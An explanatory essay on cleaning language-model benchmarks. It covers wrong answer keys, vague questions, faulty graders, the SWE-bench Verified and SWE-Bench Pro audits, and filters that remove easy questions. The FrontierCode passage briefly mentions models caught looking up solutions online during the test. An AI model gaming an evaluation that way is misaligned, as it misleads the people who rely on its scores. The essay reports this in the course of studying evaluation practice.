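Some test questions are wrong. One problem in SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, is about a person with 14 bags of cookies. The question is how many bags the person has, but the answer key gives 2, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong. Builders of language-model benchmarks, the public test sets that developers use to compare models, have good reason to correct or delete such a question. But the same clean-ups usually also remove questions that are only vague, and one well-known clean-up of a set of coding tasks removed two-thirds of the tasks.

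### The case for cleaning

Wrong answers in the key and vague questions both limit the score a good model can get. If a question has two sensible readings and the key accepts only one, a model that understands the question perfectly may still be marked wrong. When leading models get close to the limit, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on the key and move on to a harder benchmark.

Vendrow and colleagues object that real errors then go unnoticed. They built "platinum" versions of their fifteen benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and deleted questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The table shows the average results of the models they tested, with error rates calculated from the published counts.

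| Benchmark | Questions | Deleted | Average errors before and after | Error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 18.8, 4.3 | 6.3%, 1.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 10.1, 5.2 | 3.4%, 1.9% |
| The reading test with the most deletions | 250 | 86 | 56.2, 9.9 | 22.5%, 6.0% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6, 15.0 | 8.3%, 7.7% |

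On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions had caused more than half of the models' errors. The remaining errors were real, and some followed a pattern. In one problem, 4,422 students had to travel in buses with six seats. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that they needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. The models date from January 2025 and newer ones may not make the same mistake, but such patterns are hard to spot when half of the apparent errors come from faulty questions.

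Faulty questions can also distort model rankings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards.

### What the platinum sets leave out

Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable if it always, or nearly always, answers unambiguous and clearly defined questions correctly. That is a sensible thing to measure, but users also ask questions that are unanswerable or contradictory. One deleted item showed a photograph of a baby and asked whether it had socks on, which nobody could tell from the picture. A deleted GSM8K problem mentioned ten cattle stalls and later twenty. A good assistant would point out the flaw, but these benchmarks couldn't give credit for that.

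Removing 26 questions from GSM8K and correcting one reduced the models' average number of errors by only about five, so the models had given the expected answer to at least four in five of the deleted questions. Even if all 26 were typical of what users ask, leaving them out would overstate accuracy by only 1.5 points (98.1% against 96.6%), but the true error rate would be nearly twice the rate measured on the cleaned set.

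Checking only the questions that models miss biases scores upward. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and reviewers would find fault with half of all questions, hard or easy, then reviewing every question leaves the score at 90%. Reviewing only the 100 failures removes 50 of them and raises the score to 94.7%. Vendrow and colleagues found fault much less readily, but they acknowledge that ambiguous questions may remain where every model's answer happened to match the key.

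### Finding flawed questions from the pattern of answers

Truong and colleagues, at Stanford, look for questions that strong models miss and weak models get right. They start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. If that average captures everything relevant about a model's ability, then the chance of a right answer must follow the *Rasch model*, a formula from educational testing:

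chance of a right answer = σ(θ − *z*)

Here θ is the model's ability, *z* is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A more able model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so results on any two questions should not be negatively correlated across models.

For example, suppose half the models have an ability of 2 and the other half an ability of 0. The strong models have an 88% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, and the weak ones 50%. On a question of difficulty 1, the chances are 73% and 27%. Because the groups are equal in size, the covariance between scores on the two questions is half the first gap times half the second, or 0.19 × 0.23 = 0.044. If the second question instead has a wrong answer key, which the strong models match 10% of the time and the weak ones 30%, the covariance becomes 0.19 × (−0.10) = −0.019,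 and the negative value marks the question as suspect.

The researchers applied this method to nine benchmarks, using the answers of 40 to 91 models, and had people check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 were flawed. On GSM8K, an expert using it found 16 flawed questions that the platinum revision had missed.

Many of the flaws were in the grading software. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". People who checked the first 100 GSM8K questions on one public leaderboard found about 30 invalid, 28 of them because of the grader. Such questions don't need to be deleted, because fixing the grader is enough.

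The method can also flag a sound question because it tests a different skill from the rest, as Truong and colleagues point out. Some of the flaws they confirmed are also debatable. One request in AIR-Bench, a safety test, used heavy slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and scored better than models that understood it. The scoring was clearly faulty, but people do write in slang, so the request belongs in a safety test, with a better scoring rule. In MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, some flagged questions had answers so close that experts would have to debate which was best. Doctors face such cases too, so an exam that leaves them out is easier than medical practice.

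### Telling a faulty question from a hard one

A question that every model fails may be hard rather than faulty. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks that combine pictures and text. All 12 failed the same 695 questions. People checked these and confirmed faults in only 27.8%, or about 193, so the other 502 were apparently just hard.

Deleting all 695 questions would inflate scores. If a model answers 70% of the full pool correctly, its score would rise to 72.2%. Deleting only the 193 faulty questions would raise the score to 70.6%, so about 1.6 of the 2.2 extra points would be an overestimate. The effect would be larger on a benchmark with a bigger share of questions that no model can answer.

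Yuan and colleagues required more than model failure to delete a question. After removing other kinds of question, they flagged 5,477 of the remaining 8,831 for signs of possible faults, such as wide disagreement among models. Five models then judged whether each flagged question was faulty, and human experts reviewed those that at least three of the five judged faulty. They removed 1,569 questions. The human review is a safeguard, but the finished benchmark also ranks the five models that served as judges, and a model may be more likely to judge a question faulty if it got that question wrong.

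Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, use a less laborious method to pick out questions for review. They replace the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with the names of unrelated cities. If the answer key is right, the answer should now be obvious, however hard the original question was. Questions that models still get wrong go to a human reviewer. The method's selections agree to some extent with experts' corrections to MMLU, a large set of exam questions. But it probably misses many faults. If the key gives a wrong answer that is at least on the right topic, models will still choose it over a city name. If a question had two defensible answers, the swap removes one of them.

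Someone has to judge whether a competent person with the same information as the model could give an answer that a fair marker would accept. If so, the question is only hard and should stay. If not, the decision to remove it depends on whether a user might plausibly ask it.

| Deleted or flagged item | Could a user ask it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The key gives 2 bags where the problem gives 14 | Yes, and it has a right answer | Correct the key |
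| The grader rejects "$7.00" and accepts "$7" | Yes, and it has a right answer | Repair the grader |
| A question about a curve leaves out the equations | Yes, by forgetting to paste them | Give credit for asking |
| A photograph doesn't show whether a baby has socks on | Yes | Accept "can't tell" |
| A worker made a question meaningless by changing "is" to "isn't" | Hardly ever | Delete it |

Most of these faulty questions and tasks could stay in a test set if someone corrected them. Deleting them takes less work, but it can remove hard cases along with the faults, as with the mislabelled photographs in ImageNet.

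### SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks are harder to clean because the answer key is a program. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that were reported and later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. To succeed, the patch must pass two groups of tests that the model never sees. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

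OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a nearly impossible task. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had noticed that the software ignored a setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the new code to display a warning in the exact words developers had settled on in a later discussion, so a model could fix the problem sensibly and still fail.

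OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the request was and how likely the tests were to reject a good solution. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3 on either scale, or reported another major problem, OpenAI removed the task. Reviewers found 38.3% of requests too vague and 61.1% of tests unfair. These rules excluded 68.3% of tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

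At least 31% of tasks had both unfair tests and vague requests, and at most 7% were removed for reasons other than unfair tests. This supports OpenAI's view that the original benchmark was too harsh, because a test that rejects good solutions is a fault of the benchmark. But many of the tasks with vague requests could have stayed in the benchmark if they had been given better tests.

The filter was also very strict because any one reviewer could remove a task. If each of three reviewers independently had a 20% chance of objecting to a sound task, this rule would remove 49% of sound tasks, while a majority vote would remove 10%. OpenAI says the filter was probably "overzealous" but accepts this in order to be confident in the remaining tasks.

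The published figures imply that GPT-4o had solved about 8% of the removed tasks. The whole 17-point rise was a correction if the model would have solved 33% of them under fair tests, and an overestimate if it would still have solved only 8%. Its rate under fair tests is almost certainly between the two, but someone would have to write those tests for the removed tasks and run the model again to measure it.

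### OpenAI's check by difficulty

OpenAI checked whether its filter had raised scores only by leaving easier tasks. Reviewers had estimated how long each fix would take a developer, and SWE-bench Verified contained a larger share of quick fixes than the original benchmark. OpenAI therefore grouped tasks by estimated time and compared success rates within each group. A larger share of quick fixes would not by itself change these rates, but they rose, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which had the most tasks. OpenAI took this as a sign that the filter had removed impossible tasks rather than difficult ones.

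The check rules out the simplest objection, but it can't separate impossible tasks from vague ones. The reviewers estimated how long each task would take, assuming that it had no problems and that the developer could work out the solution. A vague request that needs a two-line fix therefore counts as a quick task, even if working out what the user wants takes hours.

If a benchmark has 100 quick tasks, 60 clear and 40 vague, a model that solves 40% of the clear ones and 10% of the vague ones scores 28% overall. Removing the vague tasks raises its score to 40%, even though all the tasks are quick both before and after. The rise would be the same whether the vague tasks were impossible or solvable with some investigation.

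Vague requests are common in software work. The ones in SWE-bench came from real users, and a developer who received one could read the surrounding code or ask the user. The models could read the code but had nobody to ask, so it was unfair to fail them for not guessing an unstated requirement. Still, the score on SWE-bench Verified is best read as the share of clearly described problems that a model can fix. A company whose staff write reports as vague as the ones the reviewers rejected should expect the model to fix a smaller share.

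### Why OpenAI gave the benchmark up

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only 6 percentage points higher than six months earlier. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, even though all 138 had passed the strict filter of 2024.

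In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the request didn't mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that used another name crashed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the request didn't describe. For example, developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three reported problems together, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.

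These faults affected 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An earlier analysis by the research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of tasks were flawed. If nobody could solve the 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above the best model's score at the time.

But models could solve some of the faulty tasks because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled a setting that the software's developers had added in a later version, and the hidden test required that setting. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the request for at least some tasks. Because faulty tests lowered scores and memorization raised them, nobody could tell from a score how much each had contributed.

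The audit also shows why one shouldn't delete every task a model fails. The engineers found no serious fault in 56 of the 138 tasks. Deleting all 138 would have removed those 56 too and left o3 with a nearly perfect score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of these tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and software engineers found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

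By the lower of OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score at most 73%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of these may have had tests so weak that an unfinished solution could pass, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Removing faulty tasks can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

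The review agents could also explore each project's code. OpenAI wanted them to distinguish requests that seem unclear until you read the surrounding code from requests that omit something nobody could infer. This rule is much better than the one from 2024 because it keeps requests with the kind of vagueness that developers deal with every day.

### Whether anyone would use the code

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects apply. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code. They weren't told who had written each patch, and they also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before.

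The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was still on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before it. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

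METR compared two ways of judging the same tasks from the cleaned benchmark, so none of this gap comes from excluding vague tasks. Any effect of exclusion would be additional. The gap also doesn't show that the models were incapable of better work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

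METR also looked for good patches that the tests had wrongly rejected and found them in only one of 27 tasks. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails an unfair test can still be poor. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a good solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was good. With only 27 tasks, the true share could also be as high as 19%.

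Newer benchmarks are designed to score patches by the maintainers' standard. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential. By Cognition's count, the share of bad patches that passed in the first version was 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, and even the best models of the time struggled with the tasks.

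If a model scores lower on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro, the difference does not measure the effect of leaving out untidy cases. FrontierCode's maintainers set out to write hard tasks, its marking is stricter, and version 1.1 gives no marks to a model caught looking up the solution online. To isolate the effect of vague requests, researchers would have to give the same model clear and vague versions of the same tasks and mark both the same way.

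### Answers that the grader cannot read

A benchmark can also lose answers at the last step, when software scores the model's replies. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, found that eight published benchmarks differ in how they handle a reply without a clear option letter. Some pick an option at random, one counts the reply as "yes", and some choose the option whose spelling is closest to the reply.

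The last rule can give credit for replies that don't answer the question. In MMAD, a test of industrial inspection, one model was asked whether a part was defective and replied that the object was a nail. The official grader scored the reply as closer to "Yes" than to "No" and marked it correct.

Hasan and Lwowski applied different rules to identical replies from five small open models. The choice of rule made no difference for three of the models, which always gave clear letters. The table shows the other two, with the last column calculated from the published figures.

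| Model | Unreadable replies | Closest option chosen | Marked wrong | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 66% | 44% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 74% | 52% | 83% |

The choice between the two published rules changes accuracy by 21 points for one model and 22 for the other. Dropping the unreadable replies would give Llama an accuracy of 83%, higher than under either rule. Analysts of heart scans face the same choice, but with these benchmarks people can still read the "unreadable" replies.

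People who read 110 of these replies found that the model had chosen an option in only 23%, although the closest-option rule had marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong was also unfair, because in 17% the model gave the right answer in words, such as "No." A factory that needs a machine-readable letter can reasonably count those replies as failures, but a doctor reading them would not.

The grading rule can still affect the scores of models that always give a letter. For one reasoning model, accuracy changed by 9.5 points depending on which of several matching letters in its reply the grader used. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of unreadable replies and the score under at least two grading rules, which takes almost no extra effort.

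### Filters that remove easy questions

Some benchmark builders remove questions that models find easy, which lowers scores. MMGist dropped questions that models could often answer without seeing the picture and questions that 12 models answered correctly more than 90% of the time on average. Removing these and the faulty questions cut the pool by 69% and lowered the average score by 20.3%, but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

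*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) removed most of the questions that seven leading open models all answered correctly with high confidence. It also thinned out near-duplicates and removed questions that the models could answer from the options alone, which suggests the models had seen those questions before. The best model's score fell from 84.1% to 74.3% on MMLU, and from 93.9% to 83.0% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

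These filters make sense for comparing models, since a question that every model gets right doesn't help to rank them. Removing questions whose answers have leaked is also fair. But most of the 69% of ARC that the filter removed was easy questions, which people ask all the time. The figures imply that the best model had answered almost 99% of the removed questions correctly, so the formula for the overestimate gives 0.69 × (83 − 99), or about −11 points. Someone who took the filtered score of 83% as a forecast would expect 17 mistakes per hundred questions, but the model made about 6 per hundred on the full set.
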